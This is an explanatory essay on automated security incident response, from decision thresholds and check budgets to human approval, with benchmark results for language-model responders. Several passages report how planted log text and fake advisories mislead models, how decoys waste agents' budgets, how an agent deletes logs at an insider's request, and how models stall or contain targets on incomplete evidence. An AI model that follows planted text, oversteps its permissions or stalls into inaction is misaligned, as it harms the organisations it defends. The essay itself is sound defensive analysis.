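When there are several actions in a fixed order, each has its own threshold, which is at least as high as the one before it. In the experiment, the defender could cancel users' certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally block all traffic from outside. It takes the mild step on weaker evidence and the drastic one only when it is nearly sure, much as the payroll responder isolates the server at 20% and considers wiping it at 85%. This part of the proof requires that higher alert counts always be stronger evidence of an intrusion. That's reasonable for alerts that arise by chance, but not for the forged log, where a long run of alarms eventually becomes evidence against an intrusion.

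To find the thresholds, Hammar and Stadler built a working replica of a network with 31 components, including application servers and the gateway customers connect through. They staged attacks on it, recorded 21,000 steps of alerts and logins, and used this data to simulate thousands more attacks. The learning program repeatedly nudged the thresholds in two opposite directions, simulated an attack with each version, and moved towards the one that did better.

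They then ran the learned rules on the replica against three scripted attackers. The rules stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely acted before one had begun. They did much better than acting on every alert, and better than Snort, a widely used detection program, set to block traffic by itself. In simulation, they also beat a classic method that applies a single 75% threshold to every action. The rules acted too early more often against the two stealthier attackers, whose alerts looked much like those from ordinary customers.

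Hammar argues in his later thesis that response systems with proofs of optimality had previously been tested only through mathematical analysis or simulation, so testing on a replica is a real advance. The test was still fairly easy. Each evaluation on the replica consisted of five attacks, and the program learned a separate rule for each attacker, so each rule was in effect tailored to a known opponent. An intrusion also began every 50 minutes on average, which makes the learned thresholds useless for a company that sees one a year. The model also has no way to release a hold, so it can be used to decide when to start one but not when to end it.

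### Attackers who adapt to the rule

The scripted attackers did not adapt to the defender's actions. A real intruder may learn that the payroll responder isolates the server at 20%, copy files until the evidence nearly reaches that threshold, and then pause.

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models the problem as a game. The attacker chooses when to begin the intrusion and when to give up. It sees everything the defender sees, including the defender's past actions, while the defender sees only alerts. The defender now has seven actions, including four new levels of blocking for traffic that sets off alerts.

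They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. To approximate one, a program lets both sides learn by playing against each other. Each side in turn finds the best reply to the mixture of strategies its opponent has used so far and adds that reply to its own mixture, then the process repeats.

The defender's best reply to any given attacker is still a set of thresholds, but the strategy it ends up with is partly random. Its probability of acting rises with its belief that an intrusion is under way, instead of jumping from 0 to 100% at one point. This makes sense because, with a fixed threshold, an attacker who can see the evidence would know exactly how much it can get away with. The attacker's best reply also has thresholds. It holds off or abandons an intrusion in progress when the defender is likely to act.

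In the tests, the fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted to them, while the learned strategy improved. Intrusions lasted two steps on average under the learned strategy and three under a rule based on Snort. A rule that acted on every alert brought the average close to zero, but only because it tended to use up all its actions, including cutting off every customer, before an intrusion began. The learned strategy blocked more attack traffic than any other rule tested, and slightly more customer traffic than the Snort-based rule.

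The defender's position was worst when it believed the probability of an intrusion was about 25%. Hammar and Stadler suggest that an attacker wants the defender to be unsure, but not so worried that it takes all its defensive actions. An intruder that adapts may therefore try to keep the payroll responder undecided about starting a hold. A company could counter this by randomly varying the threshold for starting a hold, say between 15% and 25%, but the rule would then be harder to audit.

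This attacker is cleverer than the scripted ones but still can't forge alerts. It controls only the timing, and once an intrusion has begun, the alerts follow the same statistical pattern whatever the attacker intends. Hammar and Stadler also did not run the learned strategies on a live network, for safety reasons. Their results support acting in stages and not being too predictable, but they don't show that either measure would work if the evidence were forged.

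### Reasons to check first

Some official advice is much more cautious about early action. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with agencies in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, tells organisations to collect evidence first and then contain the intruder without revealing that they have noticed the intrusion. Its list of common mistakes includes several quick responses, such as blocking the intruder's outside server. This achieves little because the intruder can easily get another server, and the defenders can no longer see the activity they were watching.

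The advisory's most serious warning is that an intruder who notices the containment may set off ransomware. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, similarly advises ransomware victims to isolate their systems in a coordinated way and arrange this by phone, in case the intruder is reading their messages.

A reaction like this can make the hold do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder who loses the payroll server will respond by encrypting other machines, causing a loss of 300. In each real intrusion, the hold then adds an expected loss of 30, while holding the server for two hours prevents only 20 of copying. The hold isn't worthwhile at any probability of intrusion, because both figures rise in proportion to that probability. The responder should leave the server connected while the team looks for the intruder's other footholds, then cut them all off at once.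 Waiting helps only if the team uses the time this way, because the intruder can react just as badly if the team isolates the same server two hours later.

Fragile services are another reason to check first. Taking a machine out of service pushes its load onto the others. If five servers each run at 80% of capacity and a responder removes one that looks faulty, the other four go to 100% and may fail as well. The responder could reconnect the first server within seconds, but that wouldn't necessarily restore the others. Isolation can also do more harm at particular times. If an hour offline just before the bank's deadline did more than 10 of damage, a hold wouldn't be justified even if an intrusion were certain, because an intrusion does only 10 of damage an hour.

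Containment can also destroy evidence, but this is a stronger reason not to switch a machine off than not to disconnect it. CISA recommends powering down only when an organisation can't disconnect the machine. Before disconnecting it, the responder can often record the live connections and copy the memory. If this takes ten minutes and the probability of an intrusion is 30%, the delay adds 0.5 to the expected damage, which is a small increase in return for evidence the company can't get any other way.

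The case for patience has weakened since 2020 because criminal intruders have become faster. Kutscher now recommends treating even routine malware alerts as signs that a second intrusion will follow, and removing the malware before an intruder starts working through it. Checking first still suits cases where the responder suspects someone who has been in the network for months and isn't visibly taking anything, because the delay does little harm and acting on one machine could reveal the investigation. When data is leaving or malware has just arrived, each minute of checking risks more harm, and the intruder has had less time to prepare other ways in. The payroll alert is one of these urgent cases, so the responder should hold the server unless it has specific evidence of other footholds.

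When defenders don't want to alert an intruder, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests reducing an account's privileges without removing its access. Similarly, the payroll responder could limit the speed of outgoing transfers instead of imposing a hold. If this cut the copying by 90% and the delays caused 0.2 units of harm an hour, the expected harm over a two-hour check, at a 30% probability of an intrusion, would be 1 unit, compared with 4 for a hold and 6 for leaving the server alone. A slow connection is also less likely to alert the intruder than a dead one. But the limit works only if the harm depends on the volume of data. An intruder who needs just one small file, such as a list of passwords, would already have it.

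## Limiting the number of checks and deciding what follows

A hold makes checking less dangerous, but the payroll company still loses $1,000 for each hour the server is offline. The responder therefore needs a verification budget, which limits how much time or money it may spend, or how many checks it may run, before it must decide. The payroll figures in this section are also invented.

### What to count

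For the payroll server, delay costs far more than model calls. At a 40% probability of an intrusion, leaving the server connected has an expected cost of $4,000 an hour, or about $1.10 a second. A five-second log search therefore adds more than $5 of expected damage, while the model fee might be two cents. A limit on model calls can still stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but the number of calls is a poor measure of what checking costs.

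In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited web-search agents by tool calls rather than tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. Their main reason is that an agent gets outside information only through tool calls, so a limit on calls limits what it can find out. It's also hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. They set the budget in advance and calculate the cost separately afterwards, from both tokens and tool fees. A company should record both the budget used and the cost for its responder. If the responder uses its whole budget on every alert, it probably isn't deciding when to stop.

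The limit on analysts' time should cover all alerts together, because a limit per alert can still add up to more time than they have. Suppose the security team can spend eight hours a day on the responder's questions, and each question takes 15 minutes. The team can then answer 32 questions a day. With a limit of one question per alert, 100 alerts could take 25 hours.

### Matching the budget to the action and the asset

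No number of checks can be worth more than the expected loss from the best action available now, so that loss caps the budget for checking. The table below gives this cap, in thousands of dollars, for several systems at a 10% probability of an intrusion.

| System | Loss from a missed intrusion | Loss from isolating | Loss from rebuilding if harmless | Most that checks could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
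| Test server with no real data | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Payroll server | 100 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| Server with more sensitive records | 500 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| The same server, if isolation isn't possible | 500 | – | 40 | 36 |

Making the records five times as valuable doesn't raise the ceiling, because the responder can still limit the loss to 6 by isolating the server. Removing the option to isolate raises the ceiling sixfold. The budget should therefore depend on the proposed action as well as the asset. A few minutes of checking is usually enough before a hold, since the responder can keep checking afterwards. The responder should finish its checks before asking to wipe a server, because wiping destroys evidence.

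The company needs to know which systems matter most before it can set these budgets. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3, 2025), the American standards agency NIST recommends ranking systems, data and services by importance and noting how they depend on each other, to show where to concentrate protection and response.

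### Why a fixed number of checks works badly

At a 40% probability, one more check that is right 90% of the time is worth $120, but two such checks, if independent, are worth about $4,300 together. A limit of one check would prevent the agent from running both.

The two results agree 82% of the time. If both are positive, the probability is 98%. A third check is then worthless, because even a negative result would lower the probability only to 86%, and rebuilding would still be the best move. If both are negative, a third check is worth about $100. If the results disagree, the probability returns to 40% and another pair of checks is again worth $4,300. A fixed limit of five checks would therefore waste effort in most cases, while a limit of two would sometimes stop the responder when it knows no more than it did at the start.

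A better test is whether the next check, or the next pair, could improve the decision enough to justify its cost. The limit on checks then protects against errors in the figures behind that calculation. For example, an intruder who controls one of two sources could keep contradicting the other. The next pair of checks would look worth $4,300 every time, and without a limit the responder would never stop checking.

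### Agents that keep using a source they consider useless

An agent can recognise that a source isn't helping and still keep searching it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found this in question-answering tasks, not security work. Each question required facts from two paragraphs in a small library of ten, and the agent had eight actions to search and answer. In some runs, the researchers secretly replaced search results with paragraphs from other questions' libraries, either for the whole run, for only the first one, two or three results, or from the third result onwards. So an agent couldn't do well by always giving up at the first bad result, or by never giving up.

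After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether that result was useful, so the question didn't affect what the agent did next in the original. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models also recognised a paragraph with the needed facts as useful 77% to 98% of the time, so they weren't just calling everything useless. One small model recognised such paragraphs only 57% of the time.

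Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. They usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and then answered only one of them by itself. When the surrounding software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The agents' own estimates of their chances don't explain this. Llama-3.1-8B answered immediately at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured doing so.

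### Telling evidence from the clock

It's hard to tell whether an agent stops because of the evidence or because time has passed. When a source fails from the start, the run of useless results gets longer with every step, so an agent that tends to answer late will seem to be responding to the failures.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing decisions at the same step. In the first group of cases, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The score is the share of the first group in which the agent answers, minus the share of the second. If an agent answers in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, it scores +0.30, which means it is more likely to stop after an unbroken run of bad results. An agent that decides only by the step number answers equally often in both groups and scores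 zero.

A negative score means the agent is more likely to answer when it has already found something useful. That can be sensible, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates the two effects. Without help, each additional useless result made the three smallest models 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to answer.

The table gives scores for four models that anyone can download and run. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

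| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| That permission, a stated budget and a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a written rule to stop after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
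| Budget, countdown and a price for each search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| The same stopping rule, enforced by software | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Stating a budget made the three smaller models answer, but when the source never worked, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the models made about twice as many searches without getting more questions right. Even showing them a running count of useless results didn't prompt them to stop.

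Under the enforced rule, the software withdrew the search tools after five consecutive useless judgments, so the agent could only answer. This guarantees the positive scores in the last row, so the effects on accuracy are more informative. Averaged over all the failure patterns, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for these four models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer.

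Only Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, partly followed the evidence without help. It still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised the model's accuracy from 40% to 51% when the source never worked, but the overall gain across 100 questions could be due to chance.

The main results held up on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. A stated budget can also help. Qwen2.5-7B, whose main weakness was giving up too soon, scored 33% with a stated budget, 24% with the enforced rule alone, and 38% with both.

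### Adapting the enforced rule for a responder

After a run of useless results from one source, the software should block further use of that source and let the responder try another or fall back on a default action, rather than force a guess as the rule does. Forcing a guess could only help in these tests because a wrong answer was no worse than no answer. But if the payroll responder wrongly guesses that an intrusion is harmless, the company loses $100,000.

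Agents may need help with switching too. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents a working backup search and suggested using it when the main one wasn't helping. When the main search never worked, Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. Its accuracy was 5%, compared with 50% when the main search worked. The two Qwen3 models usually switched at the first useless result. When the software disabled the failing search after five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B switched to the backup.

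The number of failures to allow also depends on the source. Five suited these tests because the sources that recovered did so after at most three bad results. In an extra test where the source recovered after exactly five, the rule stopped the checks just before the recovery and cut accuracy by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. An intruder could exploit this by filling a good log with junk until the responder abandons it. If a normally reliable log becomes useless just after an alert, the responder should move on and also report the change to a person.

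### Agents that stop with budget left

Other agents stop searching too early. Liu and colleagues gave agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits to answer difficult questions from the web. A plain agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches and fewer than two page visits, and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. It often stopped because it had concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, without tracking how much of its budget was left.

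The researchers' first remedy, Budget Tracker, gives the agent some initial advice on how to use its tool calls, then shows it after each tool result how many it has used and how many remain. An agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool scored 12.8%, about the same as an agent with 100 calls per tool and no tracker, and it cost 31% less. An agent with 10 calls per tool and no tracker cost even less but scored 10.3%.

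These results don't contradict the finding that agents given a stated budget mostly keep going until the deadline. In the web tests, the tools worked and the questions needed long searches, so continuing often helped. An agent can use a countdown to see how much of its budget is left, but not whether a particular source has failed.

A fuller system, BATS, checks each proposed answer against the question's requirements, then decides whether to accept it, investigate further or try a different approach with the remaining budget. It scored 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the same limit of 100 calls per tool. The models in these tests are more than a year old, and the tests didn't include anyone trying to mislead them.

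### How an attacker can use up the budget

An attacker who knows that a responder has a limited budget can try to waste it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, warns of "sponge attacks" that make an agent use up computing power, memory or calls to other services. False leads can also waste these resources, and are harder to notice because each wasted check looks like ordinary investigation.

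Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured how much work such leads can create in *AgentLSD*. Their agents attacked small websites built as security puzzles, where the solver exploits a weakness to find a secret string called a flag. Each puzzle had a clean version and misleading versions that each added one trap, such as a note pointing to a fake administrator's page. The real weakness and its solution stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the trap.

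On the clean versions, six models found the flag in 41% of trials. The researchers then added traps to the five puzzles solved most often and tested four of the models on them. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens, while clean successes usually took only 10 to 30 turns. A fake page that seemed to confirm a result increased Gemma-4 31B's turns from about 10 to 49, although the model still found the flag in all five trials.

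The effect on success varied much more. Gemma-4 31B kept nearly all its successes, while GPT-OSS 120B typically lost half to two-thirds of its successes to the traps that redirected it to a false target. GPT-5 also did worse, but the researchers tested it only on the five traps that were most effective against the other models.

Leaving a false lead quickly seems to matter more than never following one. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited decoys in 57% of the trapped runs and solved 87% of those, about the same as when it avoided them. GPT-OSS 120B solved only 28% of the runs in which it visited a decoy, compared with 65% of those in which it didn't. It typically spent about 14 steps on decoy pages, while the other two models spent about four.

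The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers ran only five trials per combination and no significance tests. They also didn't test harmless extra text, which might slow agents down a little by itself. A defender could fare worse than these agents because security responders have nothing like the puzzles' trusted service, which confirmed whether an agent had found the real flag. Golinelli and colleagues give the example of a forged log entry that marks a problem as resolved, which could end an investigation early.

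For the payroll server, suppose an intruder plants eight strange login records and the responder spends five minutes on each. That is 40 minutes of checking, during which the intruder does $6,700 of damage if the server stays connected. The responder can reduce this loss in three ways:

- It can give each group of signals that one party could forge its own share of the budget, so that leads from one forged log can't use up everything.
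- It can start with the checks that the intruder is least able to influence, such as calling finance on a known number.
- It can start a hold before following the leads, if the probability justifies one.

The hold helps less against a forger who wants the server offline, because each false lead prolongs the outage. The caps on isolation limit that damage.

### When the budget runs out

Unfinished checks don't make an intrusion any less likely. An intruder can escape a responder that closes every alert when it reaches its limit on checks by keeping it busy, and a forger can use the same tactic to cause disruption if the responder isolates every machine. The responder should instead choose the best action given its current estimate of the probability of an intrusion, as if no further automated checks were available. This table assumes a person can answer within two hours.

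| Probability when the budget runs out | What the responder does |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | Leaves the server alone, closes the alert and records which checks it didn't finish |
| 6% to 20% | Leaves the server connected and asks a person |
| 20% to 85% | Starts or continues a hold and asks a person |
| Above 85% | Keeps the server isolated and asks a person to approve a rebuild |

The company must also decide in advance what the responder does if nobody replies. At probabilities between 6% and 20%, the responder left the server connected only because it expected an answer soon. If none comes, isolating the server has a lower expected loss than leaving it connected, so the responder should isolate it and try a second person. If a hold is about to end and the probability is 40%, three more hours of isolation would cost $3,000 and prevent an expected $12,000 in losses from copying, so the responder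 should extend the hold within the company's limits.

Those limits will sometimes forbid it, for example in the last three hours before the bank's deadline. The responder could then limit the speed of outgoing transfers, if the company has approved that action too.

### Asking a person is another check

The responder should ask people for evidence and for approval separately. The finance manager may have evidence, such as knowing whether the company changed payroll providers. An administrator may have the authority to approve a rebuild, but that approval doesn't make an intrusion any more probable.

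If the analyst on call needs three hours to respond at night, the expected damage at a 40% probability is $12,000 if the server stays connected and $5,000 with a hold. The responder should therefore start the hold before asking.

People also make mistakes, and probably more of them when they are tired. The responder should weigh an analyst's verdict by its likelihood ratio, like any other signal. Suppose an analyst correctly clears 95% of harmless cases. The table shows what happens when the responder asks at a 40% probability and the analyst answers "harmless".

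| Who answers | How often a real intrusion gets this answer | Likelihood ratio | Probability of intrusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested analyst, secure channel | 5% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Tired analyst, secure channel | 20% | 0.21 | 12% |
| Rested analyst, but an intruder can forge the reply in 15% of intrusions | 19% | 0.20 | 12% |

Only the first of the three answers justifies closing the alert. Fatigue and a forgeable channel are about equally damaging here. A company can estimate its own error rates by occasionally giving analysts, at different times of day, past cases whose outcome it knows.

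Too many approval requests can cause fatigue. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, harmless runs produced an average of 1.6 requests each. At that rate, 1,000 alerts a day would produce 1,600 requests, which would take nearly 27 hours to answer at one minute each. The responder should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

A forged approval can make a drastic action appear authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that someone who steals an agent's credentials can act as that agent, and that a system which checks permission only at startup may keep using an outdated "allow" decision. They also describe an insider who is not in the privileged IT group but asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

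An approval should name one action on one machine, expire soon, and come from someone authorized to give it. The responder should confirm the approval through a channel that the suspected intruder is unlikely to control. The request for approval should include the original records, because an attacker may have corrupted the responder's summary of them.

### What official guidance says about automated action

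Official advice from 2025 and 2026 favours human approval for serious actions but leaves the details to each organisation. NIST recommends that an organisation's policies include criteria for choosing how to respond to risk in different situations. It also advises tuning monitoring tools until false alarms and misses fall to "acceptable levels", but doesn't give a figure. The loss tables for the payroll server are one way to decide what is acceptable.

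The joint guidance on AI agents is much more restrictive, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the guidance calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and deleting critical records. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* notes that the guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and giving agents more autonomy only as security controls mature. In July 2026, separate advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on using AI to improve cyber security took the same gradual approach and kept human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

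This clearly supports requiring approval to wipe the payroll server. It's less clear about isolating the server for four hours, which the responder can reverse but could still delay people's pay. Taken literally, the advice to avoid sensitive tasks might keep an agent away from the payroll server altogether.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* for Australian government agencies allows either "human-in-the-loop" oversight, which usually means that a person approves actions before they happen, or "human-on-the-loop" oversight, where a person supervises and can intervene. It also asks agencies to document how AI agents escalate decisions and to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

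A short hold fits the second arrangement if somebody has approved its limits in advance, the responder notifies the analyst on duty when the hold starts, and that analyst can end it at any time. Requiring separate approval for each hold would be reasonable where someone can always answer within minutes, but on a payroll server that nobody watches at night, waiting for approval would give an intruder hours more to copy data.

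## How current models behave when they can contain threats

Before a company lets a responder start holds on its own, it should know how often its model will contain the wrong thing. Most tests can't measure this because their agents only read or recommend. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave language models working containment tools in simulated incidents and scored the actions they took, ignoring any claims of containment in their reports.

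### How the simulated incidents work

In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen login, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The attacker is a language model, but ordinary software fixes which moves are possible at each stage, so it can only choose between set routes. The defending model has 15 steps, and the attacker keeps advancing while the defender investigates. At each step the defender can search the logs, fetch an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account, or submit its final report.

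A label marks each piece of evidence as untrusted, corroborated or verified. Every scenario also contains text planted to mislead the defender. The labels make the task easier than the payroll incident, where the responder has to work out for itself who could have written each signal.

Every OpenSec episode includes an attack, so the models have to decide what to contain rather than whether anything is wrong. They also have no tool for ending a containment, so OpenSec can't show how a model would manage one, including when the model would end it.

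### What the measures count

The "false positive rate" in OpenSec is the share of episodes in which the model contained at least one wrong target. The term usually means the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. OpenSec's rate also differs from the share of containments that were wrong, because an episode in which the model isolates two compromised machines and blocks one harmless domain counts the same as one in which it contains everything it can find.

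The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containments the model made after fetching trusted evidence about the target. If a model isolates a compromised machine without first reading a trusted record that mentions it, the containment doesn't count towards this rate, even though it was correct.

These are the results as of 19 February 2026, with 40 episodes per model. The last column is the number of wrong containments per 100 correct ones.

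| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containments after trusted evidence | Average step of first containment | Wrong containments per 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 45 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 42 |
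| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 4.3 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 10.6 | 69 |

In the paper, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have false positive rates of 45% to 82.5%. A version dated 3 February 2026 gave much higher rates for the same four models, with 72% for Sonnet 4.5 and 90% to 97% for the others. Such a large change within weeks suggests that the rates depend heavily on how the test is set up.

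According to Barnes, every model found the real threat when it acted, and the mistakes were in what else it contained. Those mistakes look less widespread in the last column, which gives the share of individual containments that were wrong, than in the false positive rate, which counts every episode with at least one wrong containment. Opus 4.6 contained something wrongly in 39 of its 40 episodes, but about 44% of its individual containments were wrong. For GPT-5.2 Codex, about 17% of individual containments were wrong.

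A high rate of wrong containments doesn't prove bad judgment. Given the payroll losses, isolating the server is the best move at a 40% probability of an intrusion, even though the server will be harmless six times out of ten. OpenSec counts every wrong containment equally, whether it briefly disconnects one workstation or locks the finance director out on payday.

The samples are also small. With 40 episodes, a measured rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 60%. The published test set has only 20 scenarios at the difficulty level Barnes used, so Barnes may have run each one twice, which would widen that range.

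*The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, gives the test settings. Each reply could be at most 600 tokens, and nobody asked the models to reason at length before acting. Kimi K2.5 did so by default, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no separate reasoning. The leaderboard's 9 February edition listed six models, and Barnes had added Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex by 19 February. The results don't cover models released since then, or show how these eight would do if they reasoned for longer.

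### Fetching evidence and weighing it

The leaderboard ranks models by how often they fetch trusted evidence before acting. Sonnet 4.6 ranks first, but it still wrongly contained something in 37 of 40 episodes. Opus 4.6 ranks second and has the highest false positive rate of any model.

This can happen because the measure depends on what the model fetched, not on what the evidence showed. Suppose a trusted log shows that a machine has behaved normally all week. A model that reads the log and isolates the machine anyway gets full credit for fetching evidence first. As in the payroll server example, this can be described with a likelihood ratio: the model received a signal with a ratio well below 1 and acted as if the ratio were high.

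The totals don't show how often Sonnet 4.6 made a wrong containment after looking up the target. About 28% of its containments were wrong and about 28% lacked trusted evidence, so these could be the same containments. About 44% of Opus 4.6's containments were wrong and only 37% lacked trusted evidence, so at least 7% must have been wrong even though it had looked up the target first. Both estimates assume that the published ratios pool all of a model's containments.

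It would be useful for a company to require its responder to look up a machine before isolating it, but the responder could follow that rule and still ignore what it read.

### When restraint becomes inaction

Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. In each of those 15, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and submitted a report, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage. Sonnet 4.5 still looks like the careful model in the table because it waited until about the eleventh step before containing anything and had one of the two lowest false positive rates.

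Much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent restraint comes from the episodes where it contained nothing. It wasn't especially accurate when it did act, containing a wrong target in 18 of those 25 episodes, or 72%. The equivalent figure is 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 86% for Kimi K2.5, which has the same headline rate as Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 Codex did best on this measure, at 62%, although it acted in all but one episode, usually by the fourth or fifth step.

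The payroll losses show how expensive that could be. Suppose a missed intrusion costs 100 (in thousands of dollars), a wrong containment costs 6, each affected episode has one wrong containment, and any correct containment stops the theft. Leaving out the cost of correct containments, the totals over 40 episodes are:

Sonnet 4.5: 15 × 100 + 18 × 6 = 1,608

GPT-5.2: 33 × 6 = 198

That is about 40 per episode for the restrained model and 5 for the one that acts too readily. The two would be equal only if a wrong containment did as much harm as a missed intrusion. GPT-5.2's advantage would be smaller if it often contained several harmless targets at once, or if it acted too late to save the data.

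The second possibility is hard to rule out. The paper describes an attacker who advances unless the defender contains the incident, but in a sample timeline Barnes published, the attack reaches its final stage whatever the defender does. If that timeline is typical, we can't tell from the 15 thefts how many Sonnet 4.5 could have prevented.

### Planted text

Barnes counts a model as misled if it reads planted text and then makes a tool call containing something that appeared only in that text, such as a domain name. As worded, this definition would include a model that searched the logs for the domain to check whether the text was true, so the counts may include some sensible checking.

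Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked on any model. Fake security advisories and log entries written to blend in worked best, succeeding in 15% to 45% of episodes depending on the model. Attacks spread over several steps or languages had success rates in between. Pandey and Bhujang found a similar pattern with a model that only classified and summarised logs.

A model's restraint in using containment was a poor predictor of how easily planted text misled it. Kimi K2.5 contained something in about half its episodes and GPT-5.2 in all of them, but the blended text misled both equally often. The two newest Claude models in the test were the most vulnerable to it, and the older Sonnet 4.5 was less than half as vulnerable. A company would have to test restraint and vulnerability to planted text separately, and repeat both tests whenever it changes models.

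### Acting before the evidence is complete

The same tendency appears in tasks that don't involve intruders. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated office, household, healthcare and infrastructure tasks. For each task, it listed the facts an agent must establish about the right target before acting. If an agent is about to refund one charge, reading the amount of a different charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match.

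Each model ran in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working. In tasks that called for a single action, the agents that acted did so too early in 37% to 67% of runs. When they gathered all the information first, they usually got the action right, with success rates of at least 93% in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness, though those may have been the easier runs. In tasks that called for investigating and then doing nothing, the agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs.

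The standard for acting too early was strict. The single-action tasks required six or seven lookups on average, and an agent that skipped one failed even if its action turned out to be correct. The scoring seems reliable, since people who reviewed 300 of the agents' decisions disagreed with the software on five.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues is close to the payroll problem. They took 43 single-action tasks and made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could no longer establish that the action was justified. Three models acted anyway in about half the runs, and in nearly all of those they had queried the tool that should have held the record. Having the agent check was therefore not enough to prevent the action, although the queries don't prove that the models noticed the record was missing. Telling the agents explicitly that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe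 also had no clear effect.

The agents became much more cautious when the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, acting in only 14% to 23% of runs. Agents in other tests have accepted false explanations planted in logs, so this result doesn't establish that current models are generally suspicious of unsupported reassurance. A claim that openly conflicts with the records may be easier to doubt than a well-disguised forgery.

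Changing the harness could also replace one error with another, much as Sonnet 4.5's restraint turned into inaction. GLM-5.2, one of the five models, acted too early in 66% of the single-action tasks with one harness and 29% with the other. But the share in which it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, so its overall failure rate hardly changed.

These tasks resemble incident response in that the agent must look things up, identify the right target and then change something. About a sixth of them involved engineering and infrastructure. But nobody was attacking the system or forging records, and no damage grew while the agent waited. A responder that put the payroll server on hold at a 40% probability, intending to check afterwards, would fail this test for acting before its evidence was complete. The results are a better guide to actions such as wiping the server, which should wait for the evidence.

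### Answering against a stated belief

An agent might act early because it wrongly thinks it has enough evidence, or it might act despite knowing that it doesn't. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) could distinguish these cases in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* because their agents worked in simulated puzzles and household tasks. In the puzzles, the software could calculate the exact probability of each answer from what the agent had seen.

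In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the object, the object is equally likely to be under either of the other two, so the agent should lift another. The researchers considered the evidence sufficient when the most probable answer reached 95% or, in the household tasks, when the agent had seen everything the task required. Three small models that read images as well as text gave 76% to 87% of their answers before the evidence was sufficient.

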